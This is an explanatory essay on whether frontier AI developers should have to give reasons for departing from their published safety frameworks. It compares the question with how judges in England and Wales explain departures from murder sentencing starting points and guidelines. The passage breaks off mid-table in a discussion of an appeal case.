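# Should AI developers have to explain departures from their safety frameworks, as judges explain departures from sentencing guidelines?

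## What does it mean to comply or explain, and what is an AI safety framework?

A comply-or-explain duty lets a decision-maker depart from a published standard but requires them to give reasons. The name comes from British company regulation, under which firms on the stock exchange either follow a code of good governance or tell their shareholders why they have not. Judges in England and Wales have a similar duty when they set the minimum time a murderer must spend in prison before being considered for release. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also publish standards for their own conduct, known as safety frameworks, and sometimes depart from them. Whether they should have to explain those departures as judges do depends a good deal on what the frameworks contain and who can change them.

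### How the duty works

A comply-or-explain duty has three parts. First, someone must publish a standard before the case arises, in words precise enough for an observer to tell whether a decision follows it. Second, the decision-maker must be free to depart from the standard, which is not true of an ordinary rule such as a speed limit, where a driver with a good reason for hurrying still gets fined. Third, a decision-maker who departs from the standard must record the reasons where other people can read them, a requirement that would not apply if the standard were only advice.

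Lawmakers tend to use comply-or-explain rules where they want consistency but cannot foresee every case. They still have to decide how good the reasons must be. A company could write that it shortened a test "in view of operational circumstances", but that is boilerplate, because it would fit almost any departure. Lawmakers also have to decide whether to appoint a reviewer, such as an appeal court, regulator or auditor, that can test the reasons and act on them. Some rules have no reviewer and rely on shareholders, customers or the press to react.

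Sentencing for murder combines a fixed rule with a duty of this kind. A judge in England and Wales must give an adult convicted of murder a life sentence, though this does not usually mean that the prisoner will die in prison. As the Sentencing Academy's *Mandatory Minimum Sentences* explains, the judge also sets a minimum term, the years the prisoner must serve before the Parole Board will consider release. The Board may then refuse, and a prisoner it does release stays on licence for life and can be returned to prison for a breach. Since 2003 Parliament has set starting points for the minimum term, which the judge adjusts for the facts of the case. A separate sentencing guideline limits the reduction for a guilty plea to a sixth of the term or five years, whichever is less. Most adjustments, however, are a matter of judgement, and the Criminal Justice Act 2003 required judges to give reasons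 for them.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer describes how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do at given levels of risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The industry uses "frontier" to describe the most capable models of the day.

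The frameworks cover a few extreme risks. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, names three areas on which its members mostly agree: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act on their own in ways nobody intended. Developers set different thresholds for "severe" harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular grading of AI companies by outside experts, OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Elon Musk's company xAI, in its August 2025 framework, set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

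Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will take certain precautions before going further. The level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, reproduces many of these thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it can give meaningful help to novices, people with only a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced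 the risk. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. These include sets of expert questions, simulated attacks, and trials that compare what novices can do with and without the model's help. Most developers also commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Google DeepMind adds alert thresholds slightly below the real ones to give it some warning before the next round of tests.

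The precautions are mainly of two kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, for instance by filtering requests or restricting access. The developer then has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the frameworks are looser about this step. Some developers measure that risk against a fixed point in the past. Others consider only how much their model adds to what rival models already make possible. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this second method can lead to "risk creep", with each company adding a little to a baseline that others have raised.

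In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the stronger safeguards for the model's release to that finding, which is how the conditional promise is supposed to work.

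The rest of a framework covers who makes these judgements, who checks them, and how the text can change. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the accounts of possible harm behind each threshold, though the company's leadership can override the group. When METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, all of them included deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine had capability thresholds. The other three, from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, did not, so those companies had no capability thresholds to depart from. Nine of the twelve frameworks gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

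### Where frameworks came from and who has one

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In a 2023 paper on emerging safety processes, the UK government called the same practice "responsible capability scaling." Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific precautions at each, and be ready to pause if the precautions were not in place. OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

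Later that month the practice became an international pledge. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The commitments are voluntary, but they include a requirement that matters for any duty to explain: "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

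Seven of the twelve existing frameworks first appeared in February 2025, the month of the French summit. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most complete record of the frameworks, and collects the public versions and their dates up to the summer of 2026.

| Developer | Framework | First public version | Latest version in Zhu's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | no later version |
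| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | no later version |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | no later version |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | no later version |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (formerly Frontier AI Framework) | February 2025 | 2, April 2026 |
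| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | 2.0, July 2026 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | no later version |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, April 2025 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (formerly Risk Management Framework) | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 |

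Some of these texts change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Several well-known developers have not published a safety framework. As of mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute had found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) or Mistral, although Z.ai and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other signatories without one, including Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

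Publishing a safety framework is no longer purely voluntary. California has required it of large developers since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). As a result, a company may now have two frameworks. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anyone checking whether such a company kept a commitment must first establish which document contains it.

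### Departures, revisions and disputed readings

Suppose a developer, Alder, writes in its framework: "Outside experts will test the safeguards of every High-risk model before release." A rival is about to launch, the outside experts are busy, and Alder releases a High-risk model that only its own staff have tested. This is a departure, because in a particular case Alder didn't do what the standard in force required. Now suppose Alder had changed "outside experts" to "qualified testers" a week before the release. Its conduct would then fit the text. This would be a revision, a change to the standard itself, and later conduct would be judged by the new wording. Or suppose Alder left the sentence alone, hired two engineers who had retired from the company that spring, and maintained that they were outside experts. Critics would disagree. This is a disputed reading, and nobody can call it a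 departure until someone with authority decides what "outside" means.

A duty to explain departures clearly covers only the first of Alder's three courses of action, though all three may worry the public equally. Developers can take the second, amending the framework, whenever they like, because they write their own frameworks. Judges have no equivalent, since they cannot amend the starting points that Parliament has laid down.

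Some edits are too minor to need explaining, such as when Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, the person responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence of a result. Alder's edit is material because it changes who does the testing. The Seoul signatories promised public updates, with reasons, when their approaches evolved. On a natural reading, that promise covers revisions better than it covers a single case in which a company departs from its approach without changing it.

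Disputes over what a framework requires are hard to avoid when it is loosely worded. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. xAI's Risk Management Framework, for example, referred to thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could leave them unused without departing from the framework. The Future of Life Institute also notes that some developers now make their pledges to pause conditional on what competitors do. A developer that carries on under such a condition has complied with its framework, even if it seems to outsiders to have broken its pledge.

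### What "binding in practice" means

Lawyers usually call a standard binding if a court can enforce it. A standard can also be binding in practice, even if no court can enforce it. This more empirical test is met if departures are rarer than they would otherwise be, outsiders can see them, and somebody corrects them when they are unjustified.

To judge whether departures are rare, we need to compare them with departures by the same decision-makers before they had a duty to explain, or by similar decision-makers who never had one. The text they depart from must also stay the same. If Alder departs from its framework four times in one year, deletes the sentences it departed from, and then departs once the next year, the count has fallen but the framework is no more binding. A low count also shows little about how binding a framework is if the document is full of "may" and "where appropriate".

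A departure is visible if a regulator, customer or journalist can learn that it happened, and which commitment the developer departed from, without waiting for a leak. Judges pass sentence in open court, where anyone who knows the guidelines' starting point can compare it with the sentence. Developers do most of their testing and training in private, and a fair amount of their own use of new models is private too. A duty to explain would therefore depend heavily on developers reporting their own departures.

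Correction requires a reviewer with the power to change the outcome. An appeal court can replace a minimum term with a longer or shorter one. The equivalent for an AI model would be to delay its release, add the missing safeguard or withdraw it. Only unjustified departures need correcting, so a reviewer should let a decision stand if the explanation is good. Timing is a bigger problem with AI than with sentencing, because a developer that has put a model's weights online for anyone to download cannot get them back. A prisoner whose minimum term is too long will usually still be serving it when the appeal is heard, so the court can still shorten it.

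## What must a judge explain when setting a minimum term for murder?

A judge in England and Wales who sets a minimum term for murder must state which starting point they chose and why, and must give reasons for any departure from it. Parliament imposed this duty in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Until then, the Home Secretary, a politician, decided how long a murderer should serve, after recommendations from the trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary. As the Sentencing Academy's *Sentencing for Murder* (2025) explains, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, declared this power incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights because a politician should not determine sentences in individual cases. The government responded with the 2003 Act, which gave the decision to judges but set starting points for them.

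### What the Act requires

Section 269 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires the judge either to set a minimum term or to make a whole life order, under which the Parole Board never considers release. In 2003, judges could make a whole life order only if the offender was at least 21 at the time of the murder.

The minimum term depends on the seriousness of the offence, and in assessing seriousness the judge must "have regard to" Schedule 21 to the Act, which lists starting points and other considerations. This requirement is fairly weak. *Sentencing for Murder* (Martin, 2024), a review of the law and how courts apply it, quotes the Court of Appeal in *Sullivan* (2004) as saying that a judge who bears the Schedule's principles in mind "is not bound to follow them" and could set a different term "for reasons he identifies".

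Section 270 turns those reasons into a legal obligation. In the original version of *Duty to give reasons*, as the section is headed, the judge had to explain the decision "in open court, in ordinary language". In particular, the judge had to:

- state which of the starting points in Schedule 21 they had chosen, and their reasons for choosing it; and
- state their reasons for any departure from that starting point.

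According to the government's *Criminal Justice Act 2003 Explanatory Notes* (2003), the requirement was meant to give everyone concerned "a clear and readily understood explanation" of how the court had arrived at the term. Those concerned would include the prisoner and the victim's family as well as the lawyers.

"Departure" has a wider meaning here than under most comply-or-explain rules, where it means not following the standard. Schedule 21 directs judges to adjust the starting point to the facts, so a judge who moves from 25 years to 24 may be doing what Parliament wanted. The *Criminal Practice Directions 2015 Division VII Sentencing* (2015), which guided judges until May 2023, still treated such an adjustment as a departure and required the judge to name the aggravating or mitigating features behind it. The duty therefore applies to routine cases as well as to the rare ones in which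 a judge thinks the Schedule leads to the wrong term.

The two requirements have kept the same wording since 2003, but their place in legislation has changed. In December 2012 an amendment removed the words "in open court, in ordinary language" from section 270. The amended *Duty to give reasons* instead required judges to cover the two points when complying with section 174(2) of the same Act, a general duty to give reasons that also applied to other offences.

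These provisions have been in the Sentencing Act 2020 since 1 December 2020. Section 321 covers the choice between a minimum term and a whole life order, and section 322 covers how to set the term. Schedule 21 kept its number, and the duty to explain the starting point and any departure from it is now in section 322(4).

The general duty is now in section 52(2) of the 2020 Act. As Martin notes, it requires judges to give their reasons in open court, in ordinary language "and in general terms". The original section 270 did not include those last four words. On their own they might lead to boilerplate, but section 322(4) leaves less room for it because the judge must name a specific starting point.

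### The starting points in 2003 and now

The judge chooses a starting point by deciding how serious the murder was. For adults, the two highest starting points are for murders of "exceptionally high" or "particularly high" seriousness, and Schedule 21 gives examples of cases that would normally qualify. The table compares the Schedule in the original Criminal Justice Act 2003 with the version in the Sentencing Act 2020 as it stood in July 2026.

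| Type of case | Starting point in 2003 | Starting point now |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally serious, such as the sexually motivated murder of a child | Whole life | Whole life |
| Murder of a police or prison officer on duty | 30 years | Whole life |
| Particularly serious, such as a murder with a gun or for payment | 30 years | 30 years |
| Murder with a knife or other weapon that the offender took to the scene | 15 years | 25 years |
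| Any other murder by an adult | 15 years | 15 years |
| Murder by someone under 18 | 12 years | 8 to 27 years, depending on age and type of case |

The starting point for an offender aged 18 to 20 is 30 years, even if an older person would face a whole life order for the same crime. Since June 2022, however, a judge has been able to make a whole life order for someone of that age if the crime is exceptionally serious even compared with other whole life cases.

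The UK Government (2010) introduced the 25-year starting point in March 2010, after public concern that the starting point was 15 years for a murder with a knife and 30 for a murder with a gun. The starting point for murdering a police or prison officer rose to whole life in April 2015. In 2022 Parliament added the planned murder of a child to the whole life list. It also replaced the single starting point for child offenders with nine, which vary with the offender's age and the type of murder.

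Regulations in 2024 added two aggravating factors, controlling or coercive behaviour towards the victim and sustained, excessive violence. They also made it a mitigating factor if the victim had controlled or coerced the offender. Regulations in 2025 made it an aggravating factor if the murder was connected with the end of a relationship, or if it involved strangulation or suffocation. The Sentencing Act 2026 then extended the whole life list to the murder of probation officers on duty, and to the murder of serving or former police, prison or probation officers because of something they did in the job.

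These additions apply only to murders committed after they took effect, except for the new starting points for children, which depend on the date of conviction. In both cases, a judge can use the date to tell which version of the Schedule applies, and nobody can soften the standard for a past murder by changing it before the sentencing hearing.

None of these starting points is strictly a sentencing guideline. Parliament sets them, whereas the Sentencing Council, an independent body, writes the guidelines for most other offences. People often use the word more loosely, and in the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Ian Stewart & Ors* (2022) the Lord Chief Justice described Schedule 21 as setting out "principles and guidelines". The Council does research and consults on a draft before it settles a guideline, but Martin complains that Parliament passed Schedule 21 and many of its amendments in haste,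 with minimal consultation. Under the 2003 Act a minister could amend the Schedule by order if Parliament approved, which is how the knife provision was added.

That provision has also caused trouble, because it depends on whether the offender "took" the weapon "to the scene". The Court of Appeal described the problem in *Kelly* (2011). If a man decides to kill his partner, walks home and picks up a kitchen knife, the starting point is 15 years. It is 25 if he buys the knife on the way home, although buying it makes him no more to blame.

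The court has since ruled that a knife carried from the kitchen to another room of the same home doesn't normally count as taken to the scene, but one carried into the street or onto the landing outside a flat normally does. When a knife only just counts as taken to the scene, the judge may well set a minimum term below 25 years. Martin cites one critic, Bild, who asked whether a front garden or a doorstep would be a different scene. Deciding who counts as an "outside" expert in an AI developer's framework raises the same difficulty, except that in sentencing a court can settle what the words mean for everyone.

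### A worked example

Suppose Reed, aged 30, has been threatened by a neighbour for months. One evening he puts a kitchen knife in his coat, walks to the neighbour's allotment and stabs him to death, then hides the body in a shed. Reed pleads guilty at the first opportunity, and the judge accepts that he meant to cause serious injury rather than to kill, an intention that is enough for murder in English law. By the sentencing hearing, he has spent 300 days in prison on remand.

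| Step | Calculation | What the judge might say |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 years | "You took a knife to the allotment to use as a weapon, and you killed with it. The starting point is therefore 25 years." |
| Aggravating factors | 25 + 2 = 27 years | "You hid the body, and his family spent three days looking for him. I add two years." |
| Mitigating factors | 27 − 3 = 24 years | "You did not intend to kill, and he had threatened you for months. I take off three years." |
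| Guilty plea | 24 − 4 = 20 years | "You admitted this at the first opportunity, so I reduce the term by a sixth." |
| Time on remand | 20 years − 300 days | "You have already spent 300 days in custody. The minimum term is 19 years and 65 days." |

The first statement meets the first requirement in section 322(4), because the judge names the starting point and gives a reason for it. A judge who said only "having considered all the circumstances, I set a term of 20 years" would not meet it, because nobody listening could tell whether the judge had started at 25 years or at 15.

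The second and third statements explain the departure. The judge cannot add time for the knife, because it has already raised the starting point from 15 years to 25. Avoiding this double counting can mean that most of the explanation comes in the first step, when the judge chooses the starting point. The Court of Appeal's *R v CHA* (2026) concerned a man who had killed his wife after involving their child in the plan, and had then lied about it in two courts. The trial judge gave ten reasons for treating the murder as particularly serious and starting at 30 years, then found no separate aggravating factors to add. The Solicitor General challenged the term as unduly lenient.

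Reed's judge gives a figure for each adjustment, which is more than the law requires. The judge need only list the aggravating and mitigating features and state that they brought the term to 24 years. Reed would then know which facts had counted and that the mitigation had slightly outweighed the aggravation, but not whether the judge had added two years and taken off three, or added six and taken off seven.

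Nor does the judge have to use a set form of words. According to case summaries published by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, the Court of Appeal in *R v Ryan Blackford (2006)* called it good practice for a judge setting a minimum term to give reasons by reference to the factors in Schedule 21, particularly where there was a well-known starting point. *R v Donald Mackay (2007)* concerned judges reviewing existing terms. They did not need "a formulaic mantra" of all the statutory provisions, as long as they made clear why they had departed from earlier recommendations.

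The judge next explains the reduction for the guilty plea, under the general duty to give reasons for the sentence. Reed gets the full sixth because he pleaded at the first opportunity. The reduction is also capped at five years, but the cap would affect him only if his term before the plea had been above 30 years. Later pleas get a smaller reduction. Peter Hood's judge started at 25 years and went up to 30 because Hood intended to kill and had planned the murder for a long time. According to LCCSA's *R v Peter Hood (2012)*, Hood was entitled to only one year off for his late plea, but he got another seven off for helping the prosecution, which left 22.

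The judge deals with time on remand last. A life prisoner gets no credit for it later, so if the judge forgot to deduct Reed's 300 days, Reed would serve them twice. LCCSA's *Court Users Update from the VPCACD* (2024) reports a senior appeal judge's advice that the sentencing judge must reduce the term by the number of days in custody.

Under the 2015 Practice Directions, the judge also had to explain what the final minimum term meant, including the Parole Board's role and the lifelong licence that would follow any release.

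### How much freedom the judge keeps

Setting a minimum term takes judgment as well as arithmetic. Under Schedule 21, aggravating and mitigating factors can lead to "a minimum term of any length (whatever the starting point)". When Parliament passed the Act, the government predicted in its notes on Schedule 21 that the vast majority of terms would still reflect the categories, with very large adjustments in only a few exceptional cases.

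Some of those exceptions are far from the starting point. Frances Inglis killed her son, who had catastrophic head injuries, by injecting him with heroin, believing it was an act of mercy. The Court of Appeal cut her minimum term from nine years to five, although the lowest starting point for an adult is 15. Wayne Couzens, a serving police officer, abducted, raped and murdered Sarah Everard in 2021. On the bare facts his starting point was 30 years, but he received a whole life order. The trial judge treated his abuse of police powers as a new type of whole life case. The Court of Appeal upheld the order for a different reason, finding the aggravating features serious enough to justify going from a 30-year starting point to a whole life order.

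Judges also have some freedom over the starting point itself, because the examples in the Schedule only describe what "normally" qualifies. Martin discusses a 2008 appeal, *Height and Anderson*, about a man who had paid someone to kill his wife. The trial judge set the killer's starting point at 30 years because he had murdered for money, but set the husband's at 15 because the husband had not. The Court of Appeal thought this offended "elementary justice" and raised the husband's starting point to 30 as well.

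Christopher Halliwell's case shows both kinds of freedom. In March 2011 Halliwell, a taxi driver in Swindon, abducted and murdered Sian O'Callaghan, a 22-year-old on her way home from a nightclub. He pleaded guilty, and the Crown Court's sentencing remarks in *R v Christopher Halliwell* (2012) follow the same steps as Reed's. Halliwell's lawyer accepted a starting point of 25 years because Halliwell had kept a knife in the taxi and used it. The prosecution sought 30 years, arguing that the murder had involved sexual conduct. The judge agreed with the prosecution and set out the evidence, including the victim's injuries and the state of her clothing.

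The judge then listed the aggravating features. Halliwell had abused his position as a taxi driver, planned the abduction and gone to great lengths to conceal his victim's body. She was vulnerable and had suffered prolonged terror and pain. There was little mitigation apart from the guilty plea. Even so, the judge kept the figure at 30 years, reduced it to 25 for the plea, and then deducted the 571 days Halliwell had spent on remand.

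BBC News' *Christopher Halliwell's 'lenient' murder term is appealed* reported that the Attorney General had asked the Court of Appeal to decide whether Halliwell's 25-year minimum term was too lenient. In December 2012 the court left it unchanged. According to LCCSA's *R v Christopher John Halliwell (2012)*, the court held that Schedule 21 was not a sentencing grid. The sentencing judge had to assess whether the murder was particularly serious and, if so, what term should reflect that, and could set a term below the 30-year starting point.

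Halliwell's sentence also shows a gap in the duty. The judge gave full reasons for choosing 30 years over 25, as section 270 required. But someone who heard five serious aggravating features and almost no mitigation might well have expected the judge to raise the term above the starting point before applying the discount for the plea. The judge said only that, taking everything into account, the term would stay there. Because this was not a departure from the starting point, the judge did not have to meet the requirement to explain departures, only the more general duty to give reasons. A similarly worded duty for AI developers would leave the same gap, because a developer that did no more than its framework required, in a case that seemed to call for extra caution, would have no departure to explain.

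A judge can adjust a minimum term but must still begin from the correct starting point. Stephen Pollard's judge started at 15 years for a murder that involved sexual activity and set a minimum term of 16 and a half years. LCCSA's *R v Stephen Pollard* (2007) records that the Court of Appeal found the term unduly lenient because that kind of murder should have had a 30-year starting point. The court could identify the mistake because the judge had stated the starting point.

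## Why did Parliament go beyond a duty to explain, and who checks the reasons?

Parliament went beyond a duty to explain because the government wanted sentencing to be more predictable when prisoner numbers were growing faster than it could build prisons. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, judges sentencing for offences other than murder had to consider the guidelines and give reasons for going outside them. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 required them to follow the guidelines unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. The Court of Appeal checks the reasons if the offender or one of the government's law officers challenges a sentence, and it can replace the sentence.

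### Considering the guidelines and explaining departures

Section 172 of the 2003 Act required courts to "have regard to" guidelines from the Sentencing Guidelines Council. Under section 174, a judge who chose a different kind of sentence from the one the guidelines indicated, or went outside the range they indicated, had to state why. Together the two sections created an ordinary comply-or-explain duty.

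The Court of Appeal applied sections 172 and 174 in 2008. Barrington Taylor's trial judge had used a notional term of 16 years for two robberies and two assaults. According to LCCSA's *R v Barrington Robert Taylor* (2008), the court held that section 172 imposed a duty and that judges were expected to explain in their reasons why they had departed from a guideline. It reduced the term to 14 years. Just over three months later, according to LCCSA's *R v KY* (2008), the court held that section 174 required a judge who imposed a different kind of sentence, or one outside the range, to state the reasons for departing.

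In another case that spring, the court said this was "not a mere formality" because the public, the victim and the defendant were all entitled to know why a judge had departed from the guidelines, as the New Law Journal's *Sentencing* (2008) reports. The court added that working out the reasons could alert judges to mistakes before they made them. Judges can get this benefit even if nobody reads the reasons, provided they work them out before deciding.

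The guidelines had only moderate force. In a 2006 judgment, summarised in the Sentencing Council's *Guideline Judgments Case Compendium* (2007), the Court of Appeal said that guidelines "remain guidelines" and that sentencing was not arithmetic. In the Court of Appeal's *McMorris & Ors, R. v* (2009), the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Judge, said that a judge who had considered a guideline could disregard it if following it would cause an injustice, provided the judge was "prepared to articulate his reasons".

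So injustice was already the accepted ground for departing from a guideline before Parliament wrote the interests of justice into law. The 2009 Act mainly changed the default. Judges had previously been required to consider the guideline, but now they had to follow it unless they were satisfied that there was a good enough reason not to.

### The reviews and the judges' objections

In June 2007 the government asked Lord Carter how to better balance the supply of prison places with demand. His report, *Securing the future* (Carter, 2007), recommended a working group to consider a permanent sentencing commission and a "structured sentencing framework", which would tie judges more closely to set ranges. The Lord Chief Justice (2007), Lord Phillips, told judges and magistrates that he had expected such a proposal, as a way for the government to predict how new sentencing laws would affect demand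 for prison places. A duty to consider and explain does little to help with such predictions, because forecasters cannot know how often judges will find a reason to depart from the guidelines.

Lord Justice Gage's working group, which published a consultation paper in March 2008, looked at Minnesota and North Carolina, two American states that set sentences by a grid. In their response to the paper, five High Court judges, including Fulford and Openshaw, described how the grids worked. Minnesota sorted offences into 11 levels of severity. A judge there could set a sentence up to 15 per cent below or 20 per cent above the starting point, so a starting point of 100 months allowed anything from 85 to 120. A judge could go outside that range only for "substantial and compelling circumstances", which the judge had to identify and explain. In North Carolina a judge could not leave the grid at all.

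Fulford and colleagues objected on principle to any scheme that restricted judges' freedom to do justice in the individual case. They argued that if the range is narrow, many of the sentences inside it must be too high or too low. They also objected on practical grounds that judges would pass so many sentences outside the range that the government still could not predict prison numbers. This second objection is less convincing, because by their own figures 87 per cent of sentences in Minnesota fell within the range.

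The circuit judges, who handle most Crown Court sentencing, argued more bluntly that the state brings prosecutions and should not also arrange their results. Their Council's response on behalf of 652 judges, *A Sentencing Commission for England and Wales*, supported a consistent approach to sentencing without requiring uniform sentences. It blamed legislation, rather than judges' discretion, for filling the prisons. Officials had forecast that no more than 750 prisoners would be serving the indeterminate sentences in the 2003 Act, but there were already 5,500.

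Zander's *Rejecting Carter* (2008) assessed the 24 main responses to the consultation. No respondent favoured the grid, according to the Law Gazette's *A new sentencing commission could make those responsible for policy more accountable*.

In July 2008, the working group recommended building on the existing system. The government's explanatory notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* say that the Act carried out the group's unanimous and majority recommendations. One was to merge the two bodies that then worked on guidelines, which became the Sentencing Council. Section 125 contained the new duty to follow guidelines.

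### What judges must do now

Section 125 has since moved into the *Sentencing Act 2020*, where three sections matter most:

- Section 59 requires every court to follow any guidelines relevant to the case, unless it is satisfied that this would be "contrary to the interests of justice".
- Section 60 requires a sentence within the "offence range", which is the whole span of sentences in the guideline for that offence. If the guideline divides the offence into categories of seriousness, the judge must decide which one the case most resembles, in order to find the starting point. The judge has no separate duty to stay within that category's own range.
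- Section 52 requires the judge to identify the relevant guidelines in open court and explain how the court carried out its duties under sections 59 and 60. A judge who decides that following a guideline would be contrary to the interests of justice must say why.

The offence range can be very wide. Suppose a guideline has three categories, with ranges of one to three years, three to six years, and six to twelve years. A judge places a case in the middle category but imposes eight years because of several aggravating features. In 2008 the judge would have had to explain a departure, because eight years is outside the middle category's range. Under section 60 the judge has followed the guideline, because eight years is within the whole offence range of one to twelve. The judge would have to satisfy the interests-of-justice test only for a sentence of less than one year or more than twelve,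 leaving aside reductions for matters such as a guilty plea.

Parliament therefore set a stricter test for departing from the guidelines but counted fewer sentences as departures. This largely meets the High Court judges' objection to narrow ranges, but it is much less help to a government trying to forecast prison numbers. It also means that a high compliance rate may be a poor measure of how closely judges follow the guidelines.

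English judges must explain sentences within the range as well as their departures. Otherwise, the wide range would be a serious loophole. The judge in the example must still tell the court how they placed the case in the middle category and arrived at eight years. In Minnesota, by contrast, a judge who stayed inside the grid could normally just recite the sentence. "Comply or explain" therefore no longer quite describes the English rule, since judges must explain even when they comply and must give a particular kind of explanation when they don't.

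Murder is an exception to the duty to follow guidelines. Section 59 makes that duty subject to Schedule 21, so the older arrangement still applies when a judge sets a minimum term. The judge must have regard to a standard and explain any departure from it.

### How a sentence gets to the Court of Appeal

The Court of Appeal checks a judge's reasons for a sentence only when someone brings it a case, which can happen in two ways.

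An offender who thinks a sentence is too severe can apply for leave to appeal. If the court agrees, it can reduce the sentence. It cannot deal with the offender more severely than the trial judge did, even if it finds that the judge made a mistake in the offender's favour. The compendium gives the example of a judge who overlooks a mandatory indeterminate sentence and passes a shorter, fixed one. On the offender's own appeal, the court must leave that sentence in place.

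Under section 36 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, can ask the Court of Appeal for permission to refer a sentence that looks too low. The Solicitor General, the Attorney's deputy, can act instead. If the court grants permission, it decides whether the sentence was "unduly lenient", and if it was, the court can quash it and pass another. The Attorney General is a politician, but has no power to change the sentence.

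Jordon Wilson's case shows how the process works. Wilson was 17 when he sprayed a man at a cash machine with CS gas, then punched and kicked him in an attempted robbery. The trial judge said the offence would ordinarily mean four years in custody, even after a guilty plea, but he followed the probation service's recommendation and imposed a community order with 100 hours of unpaid work. The Attorney General referred the sentence for review.

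In *Attorney-General's Reference No 22 of 2008* (2008), the Court of Appeal noted that the judge had not mentioned any of the aggravating features or given a reason for departing from the ordinary sentence. The judge later wrote to the court about the background to the offence, but the court still replaced the sentence. It thought three years' detention would have been right, but imposed two because the offender, Wilson, was being sentenced a second time and had already served part of the first sentence. Even an effective reviewer, then, may not fully correct a sentence when the correction comes late.

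"Unduly" lets the court tolerate some leniency. In *McMorris* it raised two offenders' sentences but left a third at eight years, although it thought he should have received somewhat longer. According to LCCSA's *Attorney General's Reference (No.8 of 2007)* (2007), the court also told judges not to be intimidated by the possibility of a reference if the facts, or the offender's personal circumstances, merited a lenient departure.

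Appeal courts can also uphold sentences harsher than the guidelines suggest. LCCSA's *R v Michael Eccleston* (2008) reports an appeal by robbers who received such sentences. It was unclear whether their robbery was a "less sophisticated" commercial one or a professionally planned one, and the court held that the aggravating features entitled the judge to exceed the guidelines.

### When the reasons are missing or poor

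A judge can reach a reasonable sentence but explain it badly. In *R v O'Rourke* (2021), the trial judge left several decisions unexplained, and the Court of Appeal treated them differently from one another.

Connor O'Rourke, who was very drunk, poured petrol outside his neighbours' house in Doncaster and lit it. The fire gave his mother life-threatening burns. He admitted arson, being reckless as to whether he endangered life. The guideline gave a starting point of six years, with a category range of four to ten. The trial judge sentenced him to four years, and the Solicitor General referred the sentence to the Court of Appeal as unduly lenient.

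| Decision | Trial judge | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Term after aggravating and mitigating factors | 8 years | 8 years |
| Further reduction for mitigation and prison conditions during the pandemic | 16 months, taken off after the plea reduction | None |
| Reduction for guilty plea | A third | A quarter |
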